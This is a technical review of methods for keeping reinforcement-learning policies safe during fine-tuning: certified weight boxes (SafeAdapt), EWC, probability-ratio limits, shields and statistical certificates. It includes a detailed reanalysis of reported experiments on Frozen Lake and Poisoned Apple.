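The EWC penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value but sets no fixed limit on how far the weight can move. If the new task applies a constant gradient g to a weight, the weight settles at a distance of g/(λFᵢ) from its old value. Anisimov and colleagues use λ = 5,000 in their EWC runs. If Fᵢ is 0.001, a gradient of 1 moves the weight by 0.2 and a gradient of 5 moves it by 1.0. A box with a half-width of 0.2 around the old value would stop the weight at 0.2 in both cases.

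The importance scores can also be low for weights that are dangerous to change. Fisher information is an average over sampled states, so a weight that matters in only one state out of a hundred gets a low score, even if that state is next to a hole. It is also low when the policy gives one action a probability near 1. With two actions, the Fisher information for the difference between their logits is p(1−p), where p is the probability of the first action. This is 0.197 for a difference of 1 but only 0.000045 for a difference of 10. The penalty for reducing the difference is therefore over 4,000 times weaker for the second policy, even though it has more of that difference to lose.

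Unlike a box, EWC needs neither a list of correct actions nor bounds on the network's outputs, so it is easy to use with large networks and continuous actions. It also leaves every policy reachable, including the best one for the downstream task. A developer could use both, with the box ruling out unsafe actions and EWC's penalty helping the policy keep reaching the source goal.

### Combining EWC with safety costs

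EWC preserves what the earlier policy did, whether or not it was safe. Coursey and colleagues tested this with simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The robots earn reward for running but incur a cost whenever they exceed a speed limit. Every million steps, the robot loses one or more legs or gets them back.

The comparison covers standard methods and two new versions of EWC. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward alone but gives less importance to weights responsible for costly actions, so training can change them more easily. The table also includes constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each update to keep the average cost low. Forgetting is the reward lost by the time a task returns, as a fraction of the range of rewards. All figures are averages over five runs.

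| Method | HalfCheetah reward | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant forgetting | Ant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.303 | 886 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

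Ordinary EWC made no clear difference to safety. Its cost was lower than PPO's for HalfCheetah and higher for Ant, but both differences are within the variation between runs. CPO greatly reduced the cost but forgot much more. Safe EWC had the lowest cost for both robots but lost some reward. Its cost advantage over CPO for HalfCheetah is also within the variation between runs.

Cost-Fisher EWC was about as unsafe as ordinary EWC, probably because it divides each sample's contribution by one plus that sample's cost. The cost here is either 0 or 1, so even the worst action keeps half its importance.

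Coursey and colleagues deliberately treat safety as a soft constraint, which the policy should meet on average. That suits a speed limit that the robot can occasionally exceed without harm. Their methods also handle continuous movements, which SafeAdapt cannot, but none of them eliminated safety violations.

### Limiting the ratio of action probabilities

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, in *SPoRt* (2025), restrict the policy's action probabilities instead of its weights. They start with a base policy whose chance of failing in an episode is at most ε. The new policy may make any action more likely than the base policy does, but only by a factor of at most ρ in any state. They prove that the new policy's chance of failure in an episode of T steps is at most

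ε × ρᵀ.

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, the environment's responses and the agent's T actions. If the environment is unchanged, only the action probabilities differ between the two policies. Each of these grows by a factor of at most ρ, so the episode's probability grows by a factor of at most ρᵀ. Since this bound applies to every episode that ends in failure, it also applies to their total probability.

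The factor ρᵀ grows exponentially with episode length. Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. They calculated from about 10,000 episodes, with very high confidence, that the base policy's chance of failure was at most 0.009. The table keeps that bound fixed and varies the number of steps.

| Steps per episode | Limit on failure when ρ = 1.12 | Largest ρ that keeps the limit at 0.1 |
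|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.028 | 1.27 |
| 21 | 0.097 | 1.12 |
| 42 | No information (above 1) | 1.06 |
| 100 | No information (above 1) | 1.02 |

Cloete and colleagues used 21-step episodes, which they made possible by having the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual. At ρ = 1.12, the robot reached the goal in 13.7 steps on average, compared with 14.0 for the base policy. This gain is small given that the upper limit on failure rose from 0.9% to about 10%.

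The true risk was much lower than the theorem's bound. With ρ = 100, a policy trained under the ratio limit took about 12 steps, and its chance of failure, estimated from 1,000 test episodes, was at most about 2.5%. A developer could not have relied on this before testing, because the theorem gives no useful bound once ρ reaches about 1.25. By contrast, a certified box's guarantee holds for any number of steps if the greedy action is safe in every state where an unsafe action exists.

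The ratio limit also works with continuous states and actions, does not depend on the size of the network, and needs no labels for unsafe actions. It can cover requirements about a whole episode, such as reaching a goal in time while avoiding a hazard. The developer can accept a little more risk for better performance, whereas SafeAdapt requires every listed state to pass.

The program enforces the limit at run time. At every step, it compares the new policy's action probabilities with the base policy's and, if necessary, replaces the new policy's probabilities with the closest permitted ones. Cloete and colleagues report that this takes milliseconds. The developer must keep the base policy, and that policy must choose its actions with some randomness. If it always took the same action in a state, every other action would have a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by any finite factor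 would still give zero, so the new policy could never take those actions.

### Shields

A shield checks the agent's actions and blocks unsafe ones. The developer can change the policy's weights in any way, because safety depends on the shield. A shield also protects the agent during exploration, when the agent samples actions that a greedy policy would not take. If the shield covers the downstream task, it can prevent accidents there too, whereas SafeAdapt's box protects only source-task behaviour.

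A shield usually needs a model of the environment to predict which actions are dangerous. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build one from samples. They try each action many times in a simulator and calculate a range for the probability of each outcome. For example, if 100 tries never lead into a hole, a 95% confidence interval still allows a probability of up to 3.6%. If 20,000 tries never do, the upper limit is about 0.02%. The full method's ranges are wider because it has to share its allowance for error among all possible outcomes.

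The shield uses the worst-case probabilities within these ranges and tracks how much risk is still permitted. If that is 5%, and the agent can choose between a completely safe action and one that could lead to a violation with a probability of up to 20%, the shield lets it take the risky action at most a quarter of the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that follows the shield stays within the permitted risk. They also prove that the loss in reward becomes small as the ranges narrow.

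With too few samples, the ranges can be so wide that no shield meets the safety requirement, as happened in a slippery version of Pac-Man. In the same experiments, shields that ignored the uncertainty and used the most likely probabilities often earned high rewards but frequently broke the requirement when samples were limited.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) deals with environments where physical properties such as friction or gravity can change. Its shield learns the current physics from recent movements, predicts the result of several candidate actions and adds a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. It then picks from the actions that still look safe. If none look safe, it takes the one with the best safety score.

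The long-run rate of violations is guaranteed to be at most 2% if a safe action is always available and the prediction errors stay within the margin at least 98% of the time. In tests with simulated robots, the full check ran on 7% to 29% of steps and made episodes take 5% to 45% longer. A certified box adds nothing to the running time after fine-tuning. But it cannot adapt, so if a change in the physics makes a listed action dangerous, the developer needs a new list and a new box.

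Anisimov and colleagues object that a shield can hide forgetting instead of preventing it. The policy may have learned to walk into a hole, with only the shield stopping it, so the agent is unsafe if the shield fails or is removed. A shield that constantly blocks actions can also leave the agent stuck.

This objection is weaker in the small environments where SafeAdapt works, because its demonstration set already provides a simple shield. In each listed state, the agent can take the allowed action with the highest logit. This needs no model of the environment, leaves every weight free to change and rules out the same unsafe actions as the box does. The main advantage of the box is that its guarantee applies to the weights themselves, so there is no separate component to leave out or set up wrongly.

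Anisimov and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using a shield to produce the list of unsafe actions. A shield that looks several steps ahead could identify actions that make a later accident unavoidable, and a certified box could then keep the policy from choosing them.

If the agent always knows which task it is doing, an even simpler option is to keep the source policy and switch back to it for the source task. This preserves the old behaviour exactly and places no limits on the new policy. In Frozen Lake, the task marker would make this easy. A certified box is more useful when one network has to handle both tasks without a marker, as in Poisoned Apple.

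## What the certificate guarantees and where it stops

SafeAdapt's main theorem guarantees that every policy in the certified box takes a safe action in every safety-critical state of the source task. Because the theorem covers only single decisions, its implications for whole episodes depend on which states the developer listed, which actions the list allows and how the agent is deployed.

### The theorem and its proof

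Anisimov and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. The source task has finitely many states and actions, so a program can list every safety-critical state.
2. Every safety-critical state has at least one safe action.
3. The source policy's surrogate is above M/(1+M) in every safety-critical state, where M is the largest number of safe actions in any of them.
4. The deployed agent is greedy.

The developer must also have a sound bound, for instance from IBP, showing that the surrogate stays above M/(1+M) throughout the box. Under these conditions, every policy in the box passes the exact test in every safety-critical state. The proof has four steps:

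1. Take any policy in the box and any safety-critical state. The bound holds for the lowest-scoring state, so the policy's surrogate in this state is also above M/(1+M).
2. Suppose the state has m safe actions. Since m is at most M, and x/(1+x) rises with x, the state's own threshold m/(1+m) is no higher than M/(1+M). The surrogate is therefore above that threshold too.
3. A surrogate above a state's own threshold guarantees that the greedy action is safe.
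4. Clipping keeps every fine-tuned policy in the box, so the first three steps apply after each update.

The second step of the printed proof assumes that m is strictly less than M, which is false for the state with the most safe actions. The conclusion still holds because the surrogate is strictly above the higher threshold.

The third assumption is easier to meet than it looks, because any source policy that passes the exact test also clears the threshold when the temperature is low enough.

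### Why no source episode enters an unsafe state

Suppose the agent starts a source-task episode in a safe state. If that state is safety-critical, the theorem guarantees that the greedy action is safe. If the state is not safety-critical, every available action is safe. A safe action has no chance of leading to an unsafe state, so the next state is also safe, and the same argument applies there. The agent therefore never enters an unsafe state, however long the episode lasts.

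The certificate's guarantee does not depend on how often the policy visits each state. This matters because a fine-tuned policy may take routes that the source policy never took.

The argument relies heavily on the second assumption because the labels cover only the next step. Without that assumption, the agent could take a "safe" step into a dead end, where every action might lead to an unsafe state. Dead ends are common when objects have momentum. A car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The developer can add dead ends to the set of unsafe states and recompute the labels, repeating this until no new dead ends appear. That requires knowing which outcomes are possible several steps ahead, which is harder than writing a rule about adjacent holes.

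A policy can meet the safety requirement without reaching the goal, for example by repeatedly pushing against the edge of the grid. In the SafeAdapt experiments, some fine-tuned policies stayed safe but stopped reaching the source goal.

A stricter list would rule this out. Suppose the developer lists every square except the holes and the goal, and on each one allows only moves that shorten the safe route to the goal. If the ice is not slippery, each move brings the agent one step closer, so every policy in the box reaches the goal by a shortest safe route.

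### Why the same actions give the same return

The same-action requirement gives a stronger guarantee. Let R be the set of states that the greedy source policy can reach in the source task. If another greedy policy takes the same action as the source policy in every state in R, both policies produce the same episodes there with the same probabilities.

To see why, write π(s) for the action that a greedy policy takes in state s. The probability of an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T is

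μ(s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, π(s₀)) × … × P(s_T | s_{T−1}, π(s_{T−1})),

where μ gives the probability of each starting state and P the probability of each next state. Both policies have the same starting states, all of which are in R. They take the same action there, so each next state is equally likely under both. The source policy can reach those next states, so they are in R too, and the argument repeats at every step.

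The expected return is therefore the same, as is anything else that depends only on the episode, such as its length or the chance of an accident. If the source policy slips into a hole in 1% of episodes, the fine-tuned policy does too.

A program can find R by taking the possible starting states and repeatedly adding any state that the source policy's action could lead to. R can be small. For example, if the ice is not slippery and every episode starts in the same corner of a four-by-four grid, a source policy that takes a shortest route to the opposite corner chooses an action in only six squares. The guarantee covers only those six, so if something pushes the agent off the route, a fine-tuned policy may behave differently from the source policy. A cautious developer could require the source policy's action in R and any safe action in the remaining safety-critical states.

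### When there are too many states to list

Even a finite task can have too many states. In Poisoned Apple, the state includes the positions of the agent and the remaining apples. A five-by-five grid with k apples has up to 25 × 2ᵏ states, which is 400 for four apples but about 26 million for 20.

No finite list can contain every state in a continuous task. Anisimov and colleagues tested CertAlign on Lunar Lander, where the state normally consists of six continuous numbers, such as position and speed, and two signals that show whether each leg is touching the ground. One option is to divide the state space into cells and bound the logits over each whole cell, by giving IBP intervals for the inputs as well as the weights. Wicker and colleagues used this method for regions of inputs in their work on Bayesian networks. But dividing each of the six numbers into 20 ranges gives 256 million cells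 when combined with the leg signals, and the extra intervals make the bounds looser.

Finer cells cannot fully solve the problem for the same-action requirement. Suppose the state is a single number x between 0 and 1, and the policy goes right if wx is greater than 0.5 and left otherwise. With w = 1, it switches at x = 0.5. If the box allows w to range from 0.9 to 1.1, the switching point can be anywhere from 0.455 to 0.556, so in about a tenth of the states some policies in the box go left and others go right. Any box that lets the switching point move has this problem, so requiring the same action in *every* continuous state allows almost no learning.

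The safe-action requirement can avoid the problem if both actions are safe near the switching point. Otherwise, the developer has to accept that some states will fail the check and has to estimate how often the agent encounters them.

### What a random sample of states can prove

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues face a similar problem in supervised learning, where they want a guarantee for all future inputs but have only a finite sample. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to be from its expected value. If δ is the highest acceptable error, they require

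measured error ≤ δ − √((b − a)² ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where N is the sample size, a and b are the lowest and highest possible error scores, and 1 − β is the confidence level.

For a test that each state either passes or fails, b − a is 1. With 1,000 independent states and 95% confidence, the correction is √(ln 20 / 2,000) = 0.039. To guarantee that at most 5% of states fail, the developer needs a failure rate of at most 1.1% in the sample. Halving the correction takes four times as many states. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also give a correction based on Chebyshev's inequality, √(σ²/(Nβ)), where σ² is the variance of the scores, and this correction can be as high as 0.071 for the same sample.

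Both corrections are larger than necessary if every sampled state passes. If a fraction ε of all states fail, 1,000 independently sampled states all pass with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% once ε exceeds 0.3%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of states fail, instead of 3.9%.

A single sample covers every policy in the box. In each sampled state, IBP either certifies the whole box or fails to, regardless of which policy fine-tuning produces. The fraction of states where IBP fails is at least as high as the error rate of any policy in the box, even if the developer later uses the same sample for fine-tuning.

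### Why the box must come before the sample

The calculation is valid only if the developer fixes the box before drawing the sample. A search that uses the sampled states will enlarge the box until those states only just pass, so their passing is little evidence that other states would pass. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a region computed from a single test point could be very large, but its guarantee would be trivial.

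The paper's discussion of sampling error calls for a held-out evaluation set, but its pseudocode for the image experiments uses the same data to train the network and compute the region. The resulting certificate is valid for those images, though a guarantee about new images needs a fresh sample.

Checking several boxes on the same sample also weakens the guarantee, because one may pass by chance. The simplest remedy is to divide β by the number of boxes. With ten boxes and 1,000 states, this raises the Hoeffding correction from 0.039 to 0.051.

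The developer doesn't need this remedy when shrinking one box by a series of fixed factors and keeping the largest version that passes in every sampled state. The smallest version whose true failure rate is above the limit lies inside every larger version, so it passes whenever a larger one does. The developer can therefore keep a version with too high a failure rate only if this smallest one passes by luck, and the original calculation already allows for that.

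### Why states from one episode are not independent

Consecutive states in an episode are usually similar, so 1,000 states from ten episodes contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. Suppose 5% of episodes start in a part of the map where the box fails the check throughout. There is a 60% chance that all ten episodes miss that part, in which case the developer would see 1,000 passes. The chance that 1,000 independent states would all miss it is practically zero.

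One remedy is to take a single random state from each of 1,000 episodes. But a guarantee about the average state can still be weak for whole episodes. If 0.3% of visited states fail the check and each episode has 100 steps, up to 30% of episodes could contain a failing state.

### A guarantee for whole episodes

Treating each episode as one sample is better. The following derivation for the same-action requirement uses only standard steps, but it does not come from SafeAdapt or *Provably Safe Model Updates*.

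1. The developer fixes the box and then runs the greedy source policy in 300 new, independent source-task episodes.
2. In every state of every episode, IBP checks whether all policies in the box take the source policy's action. Suppose every state passes.
3. Let q be the probability that a new episode of the source policy contains at least one state that fails this check. The chance that 300 episodes would all pass is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is below 5% if q is at least 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that q is below 1%.
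4. Now imagine running another policy from the box alongside the source policy, with the same starting state and the same random outcomes. The two episodes are identical until the policies choose different actions, which can happen only in a state that fails the check. The other policy therefore deviates from the source policy's episode with a probability of at most q.

The bound holds for every policy in the box, including the intermediate ones during fine-tuning. In Frozen Lake, where the undiscounted return is either 0 or 1, the average return can change by at most 0.01. The 95% confidence level means that if the true q were 1% or more, sampling would lead a developer to wrongly accept the box at most one time in 20.

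The limit is about 1.6% if one of the 300 episodes contains a state that fails, and about 2.6% if three do. If 3,000 episodes all pass, it is 0.1%. The formula does not include episode length, but a longer episode visits more states and so is more likely to contain one that fails.

This argument does not work for the safe-action requirement, which allows the policy to choose any safe action. The policy can therefore meet the requirement and still leave the source policy's route, and the 300 episodes contain no information about the states it visits next.

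The same 300 episodes can also bound how often policies in the box fail the source task. The developer can count an episode as bad if the source policy fails the task or if any state in the episode fails the check. If none of the 300 is bad, the developer can be 95% confident that every policy in the box fails in less than 1% of source-task episodes.

### Comparison with testing the finished policy

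A developer can instead run the fine-tuned policy and calculate a statistical bound from the results. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that a customer can run but not inspect. It counts an episode as a failure if the agent misses its goal or exceeds a safety budget, so a policy cannot pass by ending every episode early. It then uses the number of failures to calculate a Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact upper limit on the true failure rate. With no failures in 300 episodes, this limit is also about 1% at 95% confidence.

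GS and colleagues also require independent episodes and reset the simulator to a new random state each time. They repeat the test with different amounts of noise in the agent's observations and actions to find the conditions in which the policy is reliable enough.

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, bound how a policy will perform on a new task. They sample tasks, run the policy repeatedly on each, and account for chance in both the choice of tasks and the outcomes of the episodes. Episodes on the same task are not independent draws from the whole range of tasks, for much the same reason that states within an episode are not independent. In one test they used 200 versions of a grid world with 1,000 episodes on each. The number of samples they need does not grow with the size of the state space.

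| Method | What it bounds | Policies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Certified box with a complete list | Rules out forbidden greedy actions entirely | Every policy in the box |
| Certified box with 300 passing episodes | The chance of deviating from the source policy's episode | Every policy in the box |
| GS and colleagues | The chance of missing the goal or exceeding the safety budget | The policy tested |
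| Schnitzer and colleagues | The chance of performing badly on a new task | The policy tested |

Running the policy works for networks of any size, because it needs no bounds on the logits, and it can include sampled actions. It also measures success directly, so a policy can pass even if it does the source task differently.

Cloete and colleagues point out that a safety guarantee from sampled episodes does not carry over when the policy changes, so each policy needs its own test. In the Frozen Lake experiments, PPO makes 320 updates per batch. To show with 95% confidence that *all* 320 resulting policies fail less than 1% of the time, a developer would need about 870 failure-free episodes for each, or about 280,000 in total. Certifying the box takes 300 episodes in total, provided it passes the check. If only the final policy matters, testing that policy takes less work and is probably more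 informative.

Other statistical guarantees cover different properties. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes "policy certificates", which bound how far the current policy's expected return falls below the best possible return. They can be updated during training, but they do not show whether the policy has kept an earlier behaviour. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses sampled episodes to calculate a lower bound on performance when an attacker slightly alters the agent's observations.

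### Sampled actions

The certificate assumes a greedy agent. If the agent samples its actions instead, the same box may guarantee very little. With one allowed action per state, a surrogate just above 1/2 is enough to certify the greedy action. But an agent that samples the allowed action with probability 0.51 takes it ten times in a row only 0.1% of the time. Even with probability 0.99, it takes the allowed action at all of 100 steps only 37% of the time.

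Sampling at a higher temperature than the proof used can make this worse. In an earlier example, the surrogate was 0.711 at the proof's temperature of 0.25 but 0.355 at the ordinary temperature of 1, so an agent sampling at 1 could choose a forbidden action most of the time.

A developer could certify a sampling agent by requiring a much higher surrogate at the temperature the agent will use. The chance of any forbidden action in 100 steps stays below 1% if the allowed actions have a total probability of at least 0.9999 at every step. With one allowed and three forbidden actions at a temperature of 1, the allowed action's worst-case logit must then lead the others by about 10.3. A greedy agent needs only a positive lead, so the box for a sampling agent would usually have to be much smaller.

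### Exploration on the downstream task

The list contains no downstream states, so the agent may fall into the new holes many times before it learns to avoid them. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical robot would need a shield or some other safeguard.

### Changes in the source task

The proof also assumes that the source task stays the same. If dry ice becomes slippery, every policy in the box still chooses one of the listed actions, but some of those actions are no longer safe.

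The same-action guarantee has a similar weakness, because new dynamics can take the agent to states that the source policy never visited. Cloete and colleagues' theorem bounds the effect of a small change. If each outcome becomes at most ρ times as likely and the starting states stay the same, the chance of meeting a state that fails the check grows by a factor of at most ρᵀ over T steps. For example, if the original chance is at most 1%, ρ is 1.05 and an episode has 20 steps, the new limit is about 2.7%. The theorem gives no limit if a previously impossible outcome becomes possible, as when non-slippery ice becomes slippery.

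### Wrong labels and missing states

The certificate depends on the developer labelling actions correctly. Marking a safe action as unsafe restricts fine-tuning more than necessary, while marking an unsafe action as safe means the certificate can permit a policy that causes an accident. More computation or tighter bounds cannot reveal either mistake, because the proof assumes the labels are correct.

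The box does not limit weights that have no effect in the listed states. If a state missing from the list uses those weights, the policy's behaviour there can change completely.

A missing state can be an ordinary one. The proof applies to the exact numbers the network receives, so a slightly noisy sensor reading counts as a different state. The developer can cover small errors by giving IBP a range for each input, but this makes the box smaller. For states nobody thought to include, testing the fine-tuned policy in the source task is still the most practical check.

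## What the experiments found

SafeAdapt's safety guarantee comes from a proof, so its experiments mainly test whether policies can learn the downstream task inside the box and how much source-task behaviour they keep beyond what the proof certifies. Policies fine-tuned inside the box almost always learned the downstream task. In Frozen Lake they usually still reached the source task's goal, but in Poisoned Apple they lost more than half of their source-task reward.

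### How the SafeAdapt experiments worked

Anisimov and colleagues first trained a source policy with PPO, then trained it further to act safely in the listed states. They fine-tuned this policy on the downstream task in three ways: with ordinary PPO, with PPO and an EWC penalty, and with PPO and clipping to the certified box. They report repeating each experiment with ten random seeds.

The policy networks were small, with about 5,600 weights and biases for the four-by-four Frozen Lake grid and about 73,000 for the five-by-five Poisoned Apple grid.

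The results include the critical-state safety rate (the fraction of safety-critical states where the greedy action is safe) and the fraction of source-task episodes with no unsafe action. The printed formula for the second measure averages over visited states, but the reported numbers are consistent with scoring each whole episode as safe or unsafe. For example, ordinary PPO averaged 0.10 on this measure in Frozen Lake, with a standard deviation of 0.30. One safe episode in ten runs gives exactly these values, because √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.30. Most of the Frozen Lake averages can be converted to counts of safe runs in the same way.

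### One wrong square in Frozen Lake

These are the average results on the standard four-by-four grid.

| Policy | Critical-state safety | Safe source episodes | Source reward | Downstream reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy, not fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

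All three methods learned the downstream task in every run, so restricting the parameters to the certified box did not stop SafeAdapt from learning it. Only SafeAdapt stayed safe in every safety-critical state of the source task, as the proof guarantees.

Ordinary PPO had a safety rate of 0.88, but the agent still fell into a hole in nine runs out of ten. On a grid this small, only seven out of eight rounds to 0.88, so there must be eight safety-critical squares. The standard deviation is zero, so ordinary PPO got exactly one of them wrong in every run, and that one mistake was enough to cause the falls. The policy probably followed its new route on the old map, and that route passed through an old hole.

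The EWC figures are consistent with five of the ten runs having one wrong square each. The agent fell into a hole in four of those five, so the wrong square in the fifth was not on its route. Across all ten runs, the agent fell in four, reached the goal in three, and did neither in the remaining three.

SafeAdapt's policy still reached the source goal in nine of ten runs, although the certificate did not require this. In the remaining run, it avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. EWC's policy reached the goal in only three runs. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would appear only about 2% of the time if the two methods were equally good at keeping the source goal.

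### Safe but less useful in Poisoned Apple

In Poisoned Apple, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each safe apple and −1 for each poisoned one. It can continue after taking a poisoned apple, and the episode ends once it has collected all the safe ones.

| Policy | Critical-state safety | Safe source episodes | Source reward | Downstream reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy, not fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
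| Ordinary PPO | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

SafeAdapt again kept perfect safety and matched the best downstream reward, but its source reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same drop as with ordinary PPO. The fractions suggest a small penalty per step, so 1.96 would mean two safe apples and 0.91 would mean one. The standard deviation is zero, so the fine-tuned policy apparently left an apple behind in every run. Ignoring a safe apple breaks no safety rule, so the box could include policies that do it.

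This certificate would therefore not have helped a developer who wanted to keep the source policy's *performance*. SafeAdapt's source reward was competitive with that of the other methods, as Anisimov and colleagues say, but only because those methods lost about as much.

The certificate also made no difference to safety in the episodes that were run. Agents fine-tuned with ordinary PPO or EWC never collected a poisoned apple in the source task, because their routes did not pass through the states where they would have chosen wrongly. SafeAdapt's advantage would appear only if something, such as a different starting square, put the agent in one of those states. This advantage matters for a robot that people might move, but the experiment doesn't measure it directly.

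EWC's averages include one unusual run. Nine runs with a source reward of 0.91 and one with 1.96 would give the reported mean of 1.02 and standard deviation of 0.32. Nine runs with a downstream reward of 0.96 and one with −0.04 would likewise give the reported 0.86 and 0.30. The source policy scores 1.96 and −0.04 without any fine-tuning, so in one run the penalty seems to have kept the policy from learning the new task at all. In the other nine, it seems to have preserved no more source reward than ordinary PPO did.

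Anisimov and colleagues also report a downstream success rate, but it is uninformative in Poisoned Apple because the source policy already scores 1.00 before any fine-tuning. That policy's reward is −0.04, which is consistent with one safe apple and one poisoned one.

### Larger grids

Anisimov and colleagues tested how the method scales by running Frozen Lake on three sizes of a second layout, which they call "diagonal", using the same network and training settings.

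| Grid | Method | Critical-state safety | Safe source episodes | Source reward | Downstream reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | Ordinary PPO | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4×4 | EWC | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4×4 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6×6 | Ordinary PPO | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6×6 | EWC | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6×6 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
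| 8×8 | Ordinary PPO | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8 | EWC | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8×8 | SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Forgetting was much worse on this layout. Ordinary PPO became unsafe in about half of the safety-critical squares and fell into a hole in every run.

As the grid grew, EWC's share of safe squares rose from 0.67 to 0.79, but its share of safe episodes fell from 0.30 to 0.12. This is probably because longer routes pass more holes, and one mistake ends the episode. A policy with an independent 79% chance of acting safely in each of nine safety-critical squares would pass all nine safely 12% of the time.

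The results for the largest grid seem to come from eight runs, although the table's caption gives ten. SafeAdapt's downstream reward on this grid was 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Each run on this grid scores either 0 or 1, so ten runs could average 0.8 or 0.9 but not 0.88. Seven successes in eight runs would give 0.875 and a standard deviation of 0.33. EWC's 0.12 for safe episodes has the same standard deviation and fits one run in eight.

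The paper doesn't explain the difference. The two missing runs may have crashed or not finished. Alternatively, their source policies may never have become safe in every listed state, in which case SafeAdapt stops without producing a box. The second explanation would matter more, because the method would have been unable to start in a fifth of the runs. If the missing runs did start, SafeAdapt could have succeeded on the downstream task in seven to nine of the ten runs.

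Anisimov and colleagues interpret the drop at this size as a possible trade-off between preserving safety and learning. They also note that larger grids might need a bigger network or different training settings. The box could be responsible, since ordinary PPO and EWC learned the same task every time, but the drop comes from a single failed run and could be chance. If SafeAdapt and ordinary PPO were equally good and one run failed out of eight for each method, there would be a 50% chance that the failed run was SafeAdapt's.

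The results for keeping the source goal are clearer. Across all four Frozen Lake set-ups, the averages imply that SafeAdapt kept the source goal in 34 of 38 runs, EWC in 6 and ordinary PPO in none. SafeAdapt also learned the downstream task in 37 of the 38.

### Was EWC a fair opponent?

Anisimov and colleagues report only one strength for the EWC penalty, λ = 5,000. In Frozen Lake, EWC learned the downstream task in every run, so a stronger penalty might have kept more of the source behaviour without reducing downstream performance. In Poisoned Apple, the same strength was apparently too high in one run and too low in the other nine. A fairer comparison would use a range of strengths and plot source-task safety against downstream reward. EWC would still have no guarantee, but it might come much closer to SafeAdapt's measured results.

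SafeAdapt also uses better information than the EWC runs. It computes its box from the complete list of safety-critical states and their safe actions, while the EWC runs estimate each weight's importance from up to 1,000 states seen in source training. A square beside a hole that the source policy rarely visited would have little effect on that estimate. Anisimov and colleagues could have used the listed states to estimate importance for EWC instead.

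The experiments omit an obvious baseline, replay, which mixes some source-task practice into training on the downstream task. The list makes replay easy to add. After each PPO batch, the developer could take a few gradient steps that make the allowed actions more probable in the listed states, then run the exact test on the finished policy. That test takes very little computation here, since an eight-by-eight grid needs fewer than 64 forward passes. This approach would give the final policy the same guarantee as SafeAdapt, though not the intermediate policies, and it wouldn't restrict changes to any weight. SafeAdapt should be most useful where checking every new policy takes a lot of computation.

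### The extra safety training

The source policies are unusually well prepared. In Frozen Lake, Anisimov and colleagues first train the policy with PPO for up to 500,000 steps. They then train it directly to choose allowed actions, for up to 3,000 passes over the data, at a learning rate of 0.01, over thirty times the rate used for PPO. They accept the policy only if it still reaches the source goal. In Poisoned Apple, they use up to 2,000 passes on the safety-critical states and require a success rate of at least 95%.

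Besides getting the policy past the exact test, this training probably widens the safe actions' leads, and a wider lead allows a larger box. The experiments don't include a source policy with only a narrow lead in some states, so they don't show how much room to learn would remain without thorough preparation.

The safety training may also have weakened EWC, whose penalty does little to protect a lead that is already large. If Anisimov and colleagues calculated the importance scores after that training, the scores would have been lowest for the behaviour it had made most secure.

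In Frozen Lake, the extra training covers the squares on the source policy's route to the goal as well as those beside holes. This could be part of the reason SafeAdapt's policies usually still reached the goal, but not all of it, because ordinary PPO and EWC started from policies that had the same extra training and mostly lost the route. The box probably keeps the route partly as a side effect, because many squares on it are also beside holes, and limits on the weights that matter in those squares make other changes in behaviour less likely too.

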